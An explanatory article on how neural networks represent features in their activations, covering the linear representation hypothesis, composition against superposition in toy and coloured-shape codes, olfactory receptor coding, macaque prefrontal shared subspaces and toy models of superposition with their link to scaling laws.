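# How features combine in a neural network's activations: compositional and combinatorial codes

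## Activation vectors, features and the claim of a combinatorial code

A *feature* is a variable that a trained neural network represents in its internal activity, such as whether a passage is in French or whether a noun is plural. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the view that features correspond to directions in the space of a network's possible activity, and that the network's state on any input is a weighted sum of these directions. Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, also think that only a few of a very large number of features are active on any one input.

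Parts of this view go back at least to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed how several units can share in representing one concept (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The name "linear representation hypothesis" is more recent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Much of this literature assumes the hypothesis without testing it, to justify linear methods for reading or editing a network's activity.

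### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A neural network consists of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives. The list a layer produces for a given input is its *activation vector*. Just as three numbers specify a point in three-dimensional space, several thousand numbers specify a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, called *activation space*.

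Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Every layer then does two things. Its attention part brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions in the text, and its MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron", a small network of neurons) works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it, and the running total at a position is the *residual stream*. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the update in a simplified form that amounts to:

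x_next = x + attention(x) + MLP(x)

If the stream had only three numbers, a token's vector might start as (3, 4, 0). Attention uses information from an earlier word to add (0, 0, 2), which makes (3, 4, 2). The MLP then adds (4, −3, 0), and the layer outputs (7, 1, 2).

The formula is simplified. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact order, in which attention writes first and the MLP then reads x + attention(x). In the example, the MLP's contribution can therefore depend on the 2 that attention has just added. Modern models also normalise the vector to a standard size before each part reads it.

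Since everything enters by addition, the final vector at a position equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all attention and MLP parts. The MLP's output is itself a sum, as Ferrando and colleagues show: each neuron has a fixed output vector, and its activation sets how much of that vector is added to the stream. This follows from the architecture and would hold for an untrained transformer with random weights, so it does not show that the vectors in the sum mean anything. Zhao accordingly distinguishes *components*, where computation happens, from *features*, the variables that the activations represent.

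### Features as directions

On the linear view, a state breaks up into features as follows:

x = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a feature's direction and each s is that feature's strength on the current input. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses this form as its working assumption and treats s as a measure of how far the feature's pattern is present in the input.

In the toy stream, let "French" be the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), "noun" the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) and "plural" the direction (0, 0, 1). The final state (7, 1, 2) is then 5 × French + 5 × noun + 2 × plural. The starting vector held French at strength 5, attention wrote "plural" and the MLP wrote "noun". Multiplying the state by the French direction number by number and adding the results recovers the strength of French: 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 5. This is a *linear readout*. The first number in the state, 7, has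 no meaning of its own, because 3 of it comes from French and 4 from noun. Someone who inspected only that number would see it rise both for French text and for nouns, and might not understand why.

Only three directions can be at right angles to each other in three dimensions, so a fourth has to overlap with at least one of them. If "formal" had the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), the readout would give 2.2 on the same state, even though "formal" was never added to it. This error is called *interference*. Storing more features than there are dimensions, with the interference that results, is called *superposition*.

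Strength may measure different things for different features. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that for gradable properties, such as loudness or redness, strength tracks the degree of the property, while for entities and yes-or-no properties it is closer to how strongly the input supports them. On that reading, a French feature with a strength of 5 instead of 2 would mean that the text is more clearly French.

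Choosing which variables to look for is harder. One much-studied transformer was trained only on lists of Othello moves, and researchers tried to read the state of the board from its activations with linear probes, which are weighted sums fitted to labelled examples. Lee and colleagues report that probes for black against white pieces reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes on the same network for "mine" against "yours", defined relative to the player to move, reached 99 percent in a middle layer. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong variable. The hypothesis survives in this case, but that possibility also makes it harder to refute in general.

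### Two properties of a linear representation

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried to state more exactly what "linear" should mean in a note of July 2024 in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He asks for two properties:

- Composition as Addition: the network represents two features that occur together by the sum of the vectors that represent each of them alone.
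- Intensity as Scaling: when a feature becomes more or less intense, its vector becomes longer or shorter in proportion and keeps its direction.

In the toy stream, French at strength 5 is (3, 4, 0), noun at strength 5 is (4, −3, 0), and the two add up to (7, 1, 0). French at strength 2.5 is (1.5, 2, 0).

Olah wrote the note to correct an earlier definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which he co-authored, called a representation linear if features correspond to directions. This combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) separated the two claims with evidence that language models place the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, which a single direction cannot represent. Olah keeps only the mathematical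 claim. He argues that most interpretability work could adapt to features of several dimensions with little change, whereas a failure of mathematical linearity would reopen basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights.

The scaling property is a substantive claim, because a code can violate it. Suppose that a direction encodes the cosine of an angle. A value of 0.5 stands for 60 degrees. Doubling it gives 1, which stands for 0 degrees, a different angle rather than a more intense version of the first. Doubling again gives 2, which is not the cosine of any angle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls such features value-coding and counts them as a possible exception to linearity, even though a linear readout can recover them. Lee and colleagues list another case in GRUs, an older type of network, which encode the position of a token in nested shells like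 the layers of an onion. In such a code, the length of a vector helps identify the item it represents.

The two properties do not account for the normalisation step in transformers. Because of this step, doubling the whole residual stream barely changes what the next block receives, so only a feature's strength relative to the rest of the stream can affect that block.

Olah considered a third requirement, that a linear function should be able to recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but left it open and doubted that any of these definitions would last. Lee and colleagues distinguish the strong hypothesis that all features are linear directions from the weak hypothesis that some are. They count the circles as counterexamples to the strong version, although a circle can still qualify as linear under Olah's definition. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026)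 objects more broadly that the one label covers several distinct claims, including that a concept has a direction, that a linear readout can decode it, and that features share space in superposition. Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support the others. For instance, a probe can succeed even if the state is not a sum of sparse features.

### The combinatorial code

In the March 2024 podcast episode *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, and Bricken, who worked on interpretability at Anthropic. Patel wondered how neurons that each output only a number could help store more features than there are neurons. Douglas suggested picturing a plane where two neurons supply the coordinates and different regions can represent many different things. Patel took this to mean that superposition is a property of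 the space, not of a single neuron, and Bricken answered, "It's a combinatorial code."

In a combinatorial code, the set of active units identifies an item, and no unit belongs to one item alone. Such a code is attractive because it can distinguish many more items with the same number of units. A thousand units can distinguish a thousand items if each item has its own unit, but more than 166 million if each item has its own set of three. It is unclear from Bricken's remark what the units are. Neurons may combine to represent a feature, as in his exchange with Douglas, and features may combine to describe a state.

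Patel then put the larger picture into his own words, and it contains at least four claims:

- The sum claim: a model's state is a stream of information made up of features. With Bricken's account of superposition added, the features are sparse.
- The splitting claim: features are splittable, perhaps without end, so that one can expand each of them into a tree.
- The transformation claim: processing consists in one feature turning into another, or in the addition of further features.
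- The general claim: this is how intelligence works in the models and "presumably also in brains".

Bricken did not dispute the description and remarked that it resembled "good old-fashioned AI", in which programs manipulate symbols by rule, except that the symbols are now spread over many units. However, the four claims do not depend on one another, and the interview supports some better than others.

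Bricken argued for sparsity by pointing out that the world contains an enormous number of things, each of which appears rarely in the data, and that a network with too few dimensions for all of them will learn to compress. He and Patel described feature splitting slightly differently. As Patel worded it, splitting is a property of the stream. In Bricken's example, a feature for birds gives way to features for ravens, eagles and sparrows when researchers fit a larger dictionary of features to the trained model, using a tool called a sparse autoencoder. The model itself does not change. Bricken also expected splitting to end eventually, at which point a larger dictionary would fit noise or details of the data that the model does not use.

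The transformation claim also needs care, because a layer can only add to the activation vector. A feature "turns into" another when a component reads the first feature's direction and writes the second's. To remove the first feature, the component must also write the negative of its direction. For example, a layer erases French from (7, 1, 2) by adding (−3, −4, 0). The result, (4, −3, 2), represents only noun and plural. The component can be arbitrarily nonlinear, because a linear code for states doesn't limit how complicated the step from one state to the next can be.

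The wording about brains was Patel's. Shortly before, Bricken had said he expected brains to use superposition because they deal with the same sparse world. He also cited the neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen's opinion that the less-studied brain regions do much of their computing that way. Neither Patel nor Bricken offered a measurement.

### What would count against it

Patel also asked what discovery would persuade Bricken that features were fundamentally the wrong way to think about a model. Bricken named three.

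He would be troubled if the features did not predict behaviour. If researchers say that a feature stands for marriage, but strongly activating it does not change the output in a way related to marriage, then the label describes only a correlation, not something the model uses to produce its output. Experimenters can check this by *steering*, which means adding a feature's vector to the activations and observing what the model does. Failure would be damaging, but success is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a vector added from outside could push the output in the expected direction even if the model's own activations did not decompose neatly into a sum of feature vectors.

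The features might also merely cluster the data. Any method that sorts a large body of text into groups will produce groups that people can name, and the names would look just as convincing if the network didn't use those groups. Readable labels are therefore poor evidence that the network uses the features.

Bricken's remaining case was that the space of representations might be dense, a continuous manifold (roughly, a curved surface) with meaningful behaviour at every point. Discrete features would then be hard to tell apart. He thought this plausible enough to mention some experiments on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, though he said his team had not looked at them very hard.

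Olah's note, four months later, somewhat weakens this last test. If every point of a manifold can be scaled up and down along its own ray, and the whole manifold can be added to other features, it meets both of his conditions and counts as linear. He describes such a feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. The claim that activations are sums of features can still hold, but the idea that a model has a definite number of features becomes harder to defend. If kinds of bird lay along a continuous surface, each larger dictionary would divide the surface into smaller pieces, and there would be no fact about how many bird features the model has.

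When asked to define a feature, Bricken began with a direction in activation space that has causal influence on the system, but ended by calling the definition tautological. He also admitted that years of work on superposition had made him less sympathetic to other approaches. Patel worried that nobody had a clear alternative to test the picture against. Lee and colleagues similarly object that the weak hypothesis is so loose that almost no result could contradict it. They recommend that every claim specify the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the data.

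The following eight cases are specific enough for that, and they bear on Bricken's three conditions to different degrees. The cases in which researchers add or remove vectors and observe the output test whether features predict behaviour. The worry about clustering is most pressing for the work on learned dictionaries, and continuous manifolds appear in the studies of how models handle numbers and line lengths.

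## Sixteen coloured shapes: composition and superposition as two ways to code

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared several ways a handful of neurons could represent shapes of different colours, and placed them on a scale from "local" to "distributed". Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that Thorpe's examples vary along two scales, which he calls composition and superposition. The distinction helps clarify what the units are in Bricken's "combinatorial code". Olah's note is informal, and he does not claim that the idea is new.

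Suppose there are four colours (red, white, black and green) and four shapes (circle, triangle, star and square), which makes 16 objects. Each neuron is either on or off.

| Code | Neurons | On for a red circle | On for a green square | Sets of objects that a linear readout can select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | "red circle" | "green square" | 65,536 |
| Semi-local | 8 | "red", "circle" | "green", "square" | 6,902 |
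| Semi-distributed | 6 | A, D | A, B, D, E | 6,902 |
| Dense | 4 | W | X, Y | 1,882 |

The last column concerns which sets of objects a linear readout can select. Sixteen objects can form 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets, such as "all red objects" or "the black circle and the white triangle". The network is shown one object at a time, and a readout selects a set if the readout's weighted sum is above the threshold for every object in the set and for no other object.

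### One neuron for each object

In the local code, each of the 16 objects has its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter with the same title as Olah's note, call this the most straightforward scheme. They say it is easy to understand because the network's structure mirrors the structure of the knowledge it contains.

This code is also the most flexible of the four. A readout can select any set of objects by weighting their neurons 1 and all others 0, with a threshold of one half. The code can also represent several different objects at once, since a red circle and a green square turn on two separate neurons.

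The number of neurons this code needs multiplies with every new property. Objects with ten properties of four values each would need 4¹⁰ neurons, or more than a million. Learning also doesn't carry over from one object to another. If a later neuron learns to respond to the red circle, its response to the red square doesn't change, because the two objects have no neuron in common.

Olah points out that a probe for "red" would work perfectly on the local code, because it could add up the four neurons for red objects. But he does not think the code has a "red" feature. A red circle is no more similar to a red square than to a green square, and the grouping exists only in the probe's weights.

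### One neuron for each colour and each shape

Thorpe's semi-local code is an example of composition. It has four neurons for the colours and four for the shapes, and every object turns on one of each. Ten properties of four values each need 40 neurons instead of a million. A later neuron that learns to respond to "red" will respond to every red object, even in combinations that never occurred in training. Olah also values such codes for interpretability, because a researcher who understands the 40 parts can understand all the combinations.

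A linear readout can select any colour or shape from one neuron. It can also select a single object, since "red" + "circle" is 2 for the red circle and at most 1 for every other object. But it can't select some sets of objects, such as Olah's example of black circles and white triangles without black triangles or white circles.

The proof is short. Let the weights on "black", "white", "circle" and "triangle" be b, w, c and t, and let the readout fire when the sum is above a threshold θ. It must then satisfy four conditions:

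- black circle: b + c > θ
- white triangle: w + t > θ
- black triangle: b + t ≤ θ
- white circle: w + c ≤ θ

Adding the first two inequalities gives b + w + c + t > 2θ, and adding the last two gives b + w + c + t ≤ 2θ. These contradict each other, so no combination of weights and threshold will work. The neurons for the other colours and shapes make no difference, because they are off for all four objects.

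The same contradiction arises whenever a set contains two objects but neither of the two objects made by swapping their shapes. Only 6,902 of the 65,536 sets are free of it, and a linear readout can select each of these.

A network can get around the limit with one more layer, which in effect rebuilds two neurons of the local code. One fires when "black" + "circle" is above 1.5, the other fires when "white" + "triangle" is above 1.5, and a readout adds the two.

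The semi-local code can show two objects at once only if they share a colour or a shape. A red circle and a green square turn on the same four neurons as a red square and a green circle.

### Four neurons for sixteen objects

Four on/off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, exactly enough to give each object its own. This is the dense code, which Olah describes as maximal superposition. He also notes that the features are whole objects again, as in the local code, and that colours and shapes no longer have neurons of their own.

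A linear readout can still pick out any single object by giving a positive weight to each neuron that should be on and a negative weight to each that should be off. Picking out a colour is harder because each colour is a set of four patterns. There are 1,820 ways to choose four patterns out of 16, and a linear readout can separate only 88 of these sets from the remaining patterns. If patterns are assigned to objects at random, the chance that a linear readout can select all the red objects and no others is about 5 percent.

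The dense code cannot represent several objects at once. If the red circle turns on W and the black star turns on X, the two together turn on W and X, which is the pattern for a third object. Olah adds that such a code generally cannot represent objects between the ones on its list, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

### Why composition and superposition compete

Olah argues that the eight-neuron and four-neuron codes need fewer than 16 neurons because of two unrelated strategies, and that these strategies compete for the same capacity.

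Olah argues by counting states. A group of m on/off neurons has 2^m possible states. If n features can occur in every combination, there are 2^n combinations, and each needs its own state, so n can be no larger than m. If the features never occur together, n features need only n states, so the same neurons can store up to 2^m features, although retrieving them requires a nonlinear step. Olah calls the number of states "volume", and composition and superposition are two ways to use it.

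At one extreme, any collection of the 16 objects can appear together, so there are 65,536 possible scenes and it takes 16 neurons to tell them apart. At the other, the same objects only ever appear one at a time, so there are 16 scenes and four neurons are enough.

People often credit distributed representations with two benefits: they generalise to new combinations of features, and they can represent more features than there are neurons. According to Olah, the first comes from composition and the second from superposition, so a network has to give up some of one benefit to get more of the other.

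He sets aside a third sense of "distributed", which involves only a rotation of the axes. The French and noun directions in the toy stream, which were at right angles, were distributed only in this sense.

### How sparsity lets them mix

The trade-off is less strict when features rarely occur together. The eight-neuron code has 256 states, but single objects use only 16 of them. For instance, "red" and "white" are never both on, because an object has only one colour. Olah calls such unused regions "holes", and a network can store other features there.

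Thorpe's semi-distributed code does this. Olah describes it by two equations, A + B = green and D + E = square. Six neurons are enough for a code of this kind:

- Colours: A alone is red, B alone is white, C alone is black, and A with B is green.
- Shapes: D alone is circle, E alone is triangle, F alone is star, and D with E is square.

Green now uses the state "red and white", which was free. Neuron A is therefore polysemantic, since it responds to both red and green. Reading red from A alone would give the wrong answer for every green object, which is interference in its simplest form. The readout A − B removes the error, because it is 1 for red, 0 for green and black, and −1 for white. As long as exactly one object is in view, a linear readout can select the same 6,902 sets from the six-neuron code as from the eight-neuron code. The loss appears when two colours can be present at once,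 because a red object next to a white one would look green.

Two neurons per property would also be enough if "both off" stands for the fourth colour and the fourth shape. This gives a dense code with four neurons, from which a readout can select any individual colour or shape. Olah's warning that most colours are unreadable in a dense code therefore applies to arbitrary assignments of patterns, and a network that learns its own assignment may do better. However, with black as "both off", no readout can select "red or white", for the same reason as in the proof above, and a scene with a black object may look like an empty one.

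The saving becomes much greater when the number of features is large. Suppose that a model has 1,000,000 features and exactly 50 are active on any input. The number of possible states is the number of ways to choose 50 things from a million, written C(1,000,000, 50), and the number of bits needed to tell them apart is its logarithm to base 2:

log₂ C(1,000,000, 50) ≈ 50 × log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(50!) ≈ 996.6 − 214.2 ≈ 782

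Naming one feature out of a million takes 19.9 bits, so naming 50 takes 996.6 bits. The order doesn't matter, which saves log₂(50!), or 214.2 bits. If all million features could combine freely, the model would need a million bits.

Doubling the stock to two million features adds only 50 bits, while doubling the number of active features to 100 raises the total to about 1,468 bits. So the number of bits needed depends far more on how many features are active at once than on the size of the stock. If the number of active features is fixed, the stock can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Olah points to the same result in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements.

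A residual stream with several thousand numbers could hold 782 bits even if each number carried only one. But 782 is a minimum that assumes features are on or off, there is no noise, and the decoder can be as complicated as necessary. A model whose features vary in strength and whose parts read them with weighted sums will need more room.

### Smell

Smell is the standard example of a combinatorial code in animals. In experiments from 1999, researchers recorded which olfactory neurons responded to an odorant and identified the receptor in each responding cell. One receptor recognised several odorants, several receptors recognised the same odorant, and different odorants activated different combinations of receptors. The review *Odor coding in the mammalian olfactory epithelium* (Kurian, Naressi and colleagues, 2021) adds that different concentrations of one odorant also activate different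 sets of receptors. A stronger smell can therefore change which units are active, unlike in Olah's Intensity as Scaling.

The degree of overlap varies between odorants. In *Receptor Allosterism Governs the Coding of Configurational Walnut Aroma*, Hopf, Haag and colleagues (2026) exposed 766 variants of human odorant receptors to one of the two main components of walnut smell. Only one receptor, OR2J2, responded, as in a local code. But when they tested OR2J2 on 190 important food odorants and a series of related chemicals, 47 substances activated it, so the receptor is not specific to the walnut odorant.

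The smell of walnut also differs from the smells of its two components. The first component alone smells of oatmeal and the second, sotolon, smells of fenugreek, but in roughly equal concentrations they smell of walnut. A code may therefore add up at the receptors without the sensations adding up.

Addition is a fair approximation of how olfactory receptors respond to odour mixtures. *Stable olfactory receptor activation across odor complexity* (2025) reports that responses to mixtures usually fell between the responses to their components and often matched linear predictions, with some exceptions. The number of active receptors stayed about the same as mixtures became more complex. A plain sum would have activated more receptors, so the combined response is closer to an average.

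Humans have about 400 types of smell receptor. If each smell activated ten of them, there would be about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations. That figure doesn't establish how many smells people can tell apart, but one well-known experiment seemed to show that the number is enormous. Bushdid and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Can Discriminate More than 1 Trillion Olfactory Stimuli*, made mixtures of 10, 20 or 30 molecules from a collection of 128. Volunteers sniffed three vials, two of which held the same mixture, and tried to pick out the odd one. The more molecules two mixtures shared, the harder they were to tell apart. When the mixtures shared roughly half of their molecules, about half of the pairs were distinguishable.

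Bushdid and colleagues could not test a trillion smells, so they calculated the rest from the about 1.5 × 10²⁹ possible mixtures of 30 molecules. They treated the number of molecules that two mixtures do not share as the distance between them, and calculated that 1.72 trillion balls with the critical distance as their diameter would fit into the space of all mixtures.

Two 2015 papers rejected this calculation. In *On the dimensionality of odor space*, Meister applied it to an imaginary microbe that finds every odorant either attractive (+1) or repellent (−1). The microbe adds up the values of the 30 odorants in a mixture and gives one of three responses: "yum" above 2, "yuck" below −2 and "meh" in between. It can distinguish only three classes of smell, but the calculation gives about 900 billion. The error is to infer how many mixtures can all be told apart from how often two can be. Half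 of all pairs at the critical distance may well produce different responses, but with only three responses available, at least two of any four mixtures must produce the same one.

Meister then simulated human colour vision, where the right answer is known to be a few million at most, and the method gave more than 10²⁷ colours. Finally, he fitted the volunteers' results with a model in which every smell is a point on a circle, blurred by noise. The model has one adjustable number and allows only about ten distinguishable smells, yet it matched the data well. He argues that the experiment can't be used to determine whether people can distinguish ten smells or a trillion, and does not claim that the true number is ten.

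Gerkin and Castro, in *The number of olfactory stimuli that humans can discriminate is still unknown*, found a separate statistical fault. The original analysis counted a pair or a volunteer as successful if the score was significantly better than chance. With more volunteers, smaller differences become significant, so the critical distance shrinks and the estimate rises sharply. With about 100 more volunteers of the same ability, the analysis would have counted all 10²⁹ mixtures as distinguishable, while a moderately stricter significance test would have given fewer than 5,000. They also showed that the formula gives an upper bound, so even if the method were sound, the result should have been stated as "at most" rather than "at least".

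Both criticisms seem to refute the estimate, though they leave open how many smells people can distinguish. The figure of 782 bits calls for the same caution, because C(1,000,000, 50) counts the states a code could have. Only measurements can establish how many of those states a network produces and how many its later layers can distinguish.

### Coloured shapes in the monkey brain

The olfactory receptors show neurons combining to represent an odorant. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, looked for composition, and they happened to use coloured shapes. Two macaques saw objects that varied gradually between red and green and, independently, between two shapes that the researchers called "bunny" and "tee". The monkeys answered by looking at one of four targets, under three sets of rules:

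- S1: judge the shape. Bunny means upper left, tee means lower right.
- C1: judge the colour. Green means upper left, red means lower right.
- C2: judge the colour. Green means lower left, red means upper right.

C1 therefore combines the judgement of C2 with the eye movements of S1. The rules changed once a monkey reached 70 percent correct. The monkey got no cue to the new rules and had to work them out from its rewards. During the task, the researchers recorded 1,081 neurons in five brain regions, 480 of them in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is important for controlling behaviour.

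If the brain reuses parts, a colour readout fit during C2 should also work during C1. It did in the prefrontal cortex, and a readout fit during C1 also worked during C2. A readout for eye movements transferred between S1 and C1. Tafazoli and colleagues call the directions these readouts find "shared subspaces". Single neurons in all five regions responded to mixtures of colour, shape, movement and other variables. The parts were therefore directions in the activity of many neurons, more like A + B = green than like a neuron for "green".

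The design has a possible confound. In both colour tasks, the correct response was to look right for red and left for green, so a code for left and right could be mistaken for a shared code for colour. Tafazoli and colleagues ran further controls for movement, and the timing also favours a shared colour code, because the transferred colour signal appeared about 65 milliseconds after the object and the transferred movement signal at about 128 milliseconds.

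They also found that during C1, the strength of the colour signal on a given trial predicted the strength of the movement signal shortly afterwards, but only for the pair of targets that C1 used. During C2, the same colour signal predicted movement towards the other pair. This resembles the transformation claim from the podcast, with the current task determining which feature the colour is transformed into.

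When tasks share parts, the wrong part can interfere. The prefrontal cortex appeared to limit this interference by scaling the parts up or down. As the monkeys discovered that C1 had replaced S1, the accuracy of the shared colour readout rose from 64 to 69 percent, while the accuracy of the shape readout fell from 53 to 49 percent, which is chance. These changes are small, and the colour readout was still often wrong at the end.

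The sharing also varied by brain region. Movement transferred in every region, but colour transferred more weakly and later in three other regions and not significantly in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Other experiments have found separate representations for each task, which avoid interference but cannot carry learning from one task to another. Tafazoli and colleagues suggest that their monkeys shared representations because they had to keep relearning which task was in effect.

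The monkeys had practised all three tasks for months, so the experiment could not test whether shared parts help with a new combination. Some evidence comes from human experiments described in *Cognitive Control*, a review. People given rules in unfamiliar combinations often responded correctly on the first trial. Readouts fitted to brain scans from familiar tasks also worked on the new combinations, again in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

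## Small trained networks that store and compute with overlapping features

Thorpe designed his codes by hand. To find out whether training also produces overlapping codes, researchers train small networks on data in which they know every feature. Elhage and others at Anthropic built the best-known example, which only stores features. Later researchers have studied whether small networks can also compute with overlapping features.

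### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. In the simplest case there are five features and two numbers. Each feature is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network computes:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

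Here x is the list of five strengths and h is the pair of numbers that stores them. W gives each feature a direction in the plane, and Wᵀ reads each feature back along the same direction. The bias b adds a constant to each readout, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Training reduces the squared difference between input and output, and can weight errors on some features more heavily than on others.

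If all features are active most of the time, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and does not store the other three. As the features become sparser, it stores more of them, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions. When five equally important features are each active on 5 percent of inputs, their directions form a regular pentagon.

The ReLU makes this possible. Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without it, and it never stored more than two features in two dimensions, however sparse they were. In a purely linear network, the interference from an extra feature always increases the loss at least as much as representing the feature reduces it. With a ReLU, negative interference adds no error as long as only one feature is active. If one member of an opposite pair has strength 1, the readout for the other is −1, which the ReLU turns into the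 correct answer, 0. But if both are active at the same strength, they cancel, and the network outputs 0 for both.

The pentagon works in a similar way. Call the features A, B, C, D and E in order around it, and give each a direction of length 1. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. Features that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart and overlap by cos 144° = −0.809. A bias of −0.309 exactly cancels the interference between neighbours. The outputs are then:

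| Active at strength 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the network identifies the active features correctly. In the third, A and C are active, but the network outputs only B. The readout for A is 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the same happens to C. B lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, which leaves 0.309 after the bias. The output is the same as if B alone had been active at a strength of about 0.62.

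The strengths are also slightly off. A on its own comes out at 0.69 because the bias reduces the true signal along with the interference. Longer direction vectors can correct this, and the trained networks do lengthen them, though with a smaller bias than in this example. But if the vectors are long enough for A alone to come out at exactly 1, A and B together come out at 1.45 each, so the network can only trade one error for another.

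Five of the ten possible pairs are 144 degrees apart, so the pentagon fails on half of all pairs. It is still a good solution for sparse data. If each feature is independently active 5 percent of the time, 90 percent of inputs with any active feature have exactly one, and only about 5 percent consist of a failing pair. If each feature were active half the time, 81 percent of all inputs would have two or more active features.

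The network can also reduce the damage through how it arranges features. Elhage and colleagues found that features that often occur together end up at right angles if there is room, and otherwise close together. Features that rarely occur together tend to point in opposing directions. In the pentagon, this would put features that rarely occur together 144 degrees apart, the angle at which combinations fail. The six-neuron code for coloured shapes similarly relied on colours that don't normally occur together when it used "red and white" to mean green.

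Features that occur together can also merge. One experiment used six features in three pairs. The two features in a pair were always active together, but their strengths varied independently. When the pairs were rarely active, the six feature directions formed a hexagon, with paired features next to each other. As the pairs became active more often, each pair's directions moved towards a single shared direction, which represented roughly the sum of the two strengths but not the difference. A direction in a network may therefore represent several features that the network no longer separates.

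With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed many small groups, such as pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, with little interference between groups. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself, which is one half in an opposite pair and two fifths in a pentagon. They warned that this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might partly be a peculiarity of their model. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced many of the main results. The Redwood group also found that the conditions under which features share dimensions look quite different with other activation functions.

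These experiments show superposition more directly than any study of a language model can, because the researchers created the features and knew what each direction represented. They also chose to make the features sparse. The results therefore support Bricken's argument that a network with too few dimensions will compress sparse features, but they do not establish that the features of language are sparse enough for this to happen. Researchers also disagree about how much the neurons of large models overlap.

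### How many directions fit

In two dimensions, five directions already overlap heavily. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a huge number of directions can be almost at right angles to one another. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known lower bound on the overlap. If ν directions of length 1 share m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

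√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

or more, regardless of sign. When ν is much larger than m, this is close to 1/√m. Three directions in a plane can reach the bound, which is 0.5, by forming a triangle. Five can't reach theirs, which is 0.61, because all pairs can overlap equally only if there are at most m(m + 1)/2 directions. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.016, or 1/64.

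Interference from many active features adds up, so the total error can be large even when any two features overlap only slightly. Suppose that the million directions are random and that 50 features are active at strength 1. Each active feature typically shifts the readout of any other feature by 1/64, in either direction. These shifts partly cancel, so the total from 50 of them is typically √50/64, or 0.11. If a readout counts a feature as active when its value is above 0.5, about three of the million inactive features will wrongly be counted as active. With 200 active features, the typical error doubles to 0.22, and the number wrongly counted rises to about 12,000. As in the count of bits for sparse features, the number of features active at once matters much more than the total number of features.

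Compressed sensing gives a more general limit. To recover any list of n numbers of which at most k are not zero, the number of dimensions m must be at least proportional to

k × log(n/k)

For a million features with 50 active, this is about 495 (using natural logarithms) times a constant that depends on the setting. Elhage and colleagues show that their toy model cannot recover its inputs accurately with fewer dimensions than this limit. It may need considerably more, because compressed sensing algorithms can search for the sparsest list that fits the stored numbers, while the toy model has only one weighted sum per feature and a ReLU.

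Elhage and colleagues point out that the formula allows the number of features to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, like the number of states in Olah's codes, only if the number of active features stays the same. In their model, each feature has a fixed chance of being active, so doubling the number of features also doubles the average number of active ones, and k × log(n/k) doubles from 495 to 990. The number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. In their experiments, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned.

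### Wider models and smaller errors

If overlap causes errors, and overlap shrinks as a model gets wider (as its residual stream gains dimensions), then wider models should make fewer errors. Liu and colleagues used this to explain part of the *scaling laws*, which describe how a language model's loss (the average error that training tries to reduce) falls regularly as the model grows.

They modified the toy model so that some features were much more common than others, as words are in a language, and used up to 10,240 features. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights a little at every step. With strong weight decay, the network ignored rare features. When they reversed it to push each feature's vector towards length 1, the network stored all the features, with overlap between them.

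The two kinds of network improved with width in different ways. With little superposition, the error comes from the features that the network leaves out, so the benefit of extra dimensions depends on how common the next features are. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2, the theory predicts that the loss is proportional to 1/width^0.2, so doubling the width reduces it by only 13 percent. With strong superposition, the error comes from overlap between features. The squared overlaps are proportional to 1/width, and so is the loss, so doubling the width halves it. The loss followed this 1/width relationship for many frequency distributions, but not for very uneven ones, where rare features with large overlaps dominated the error.

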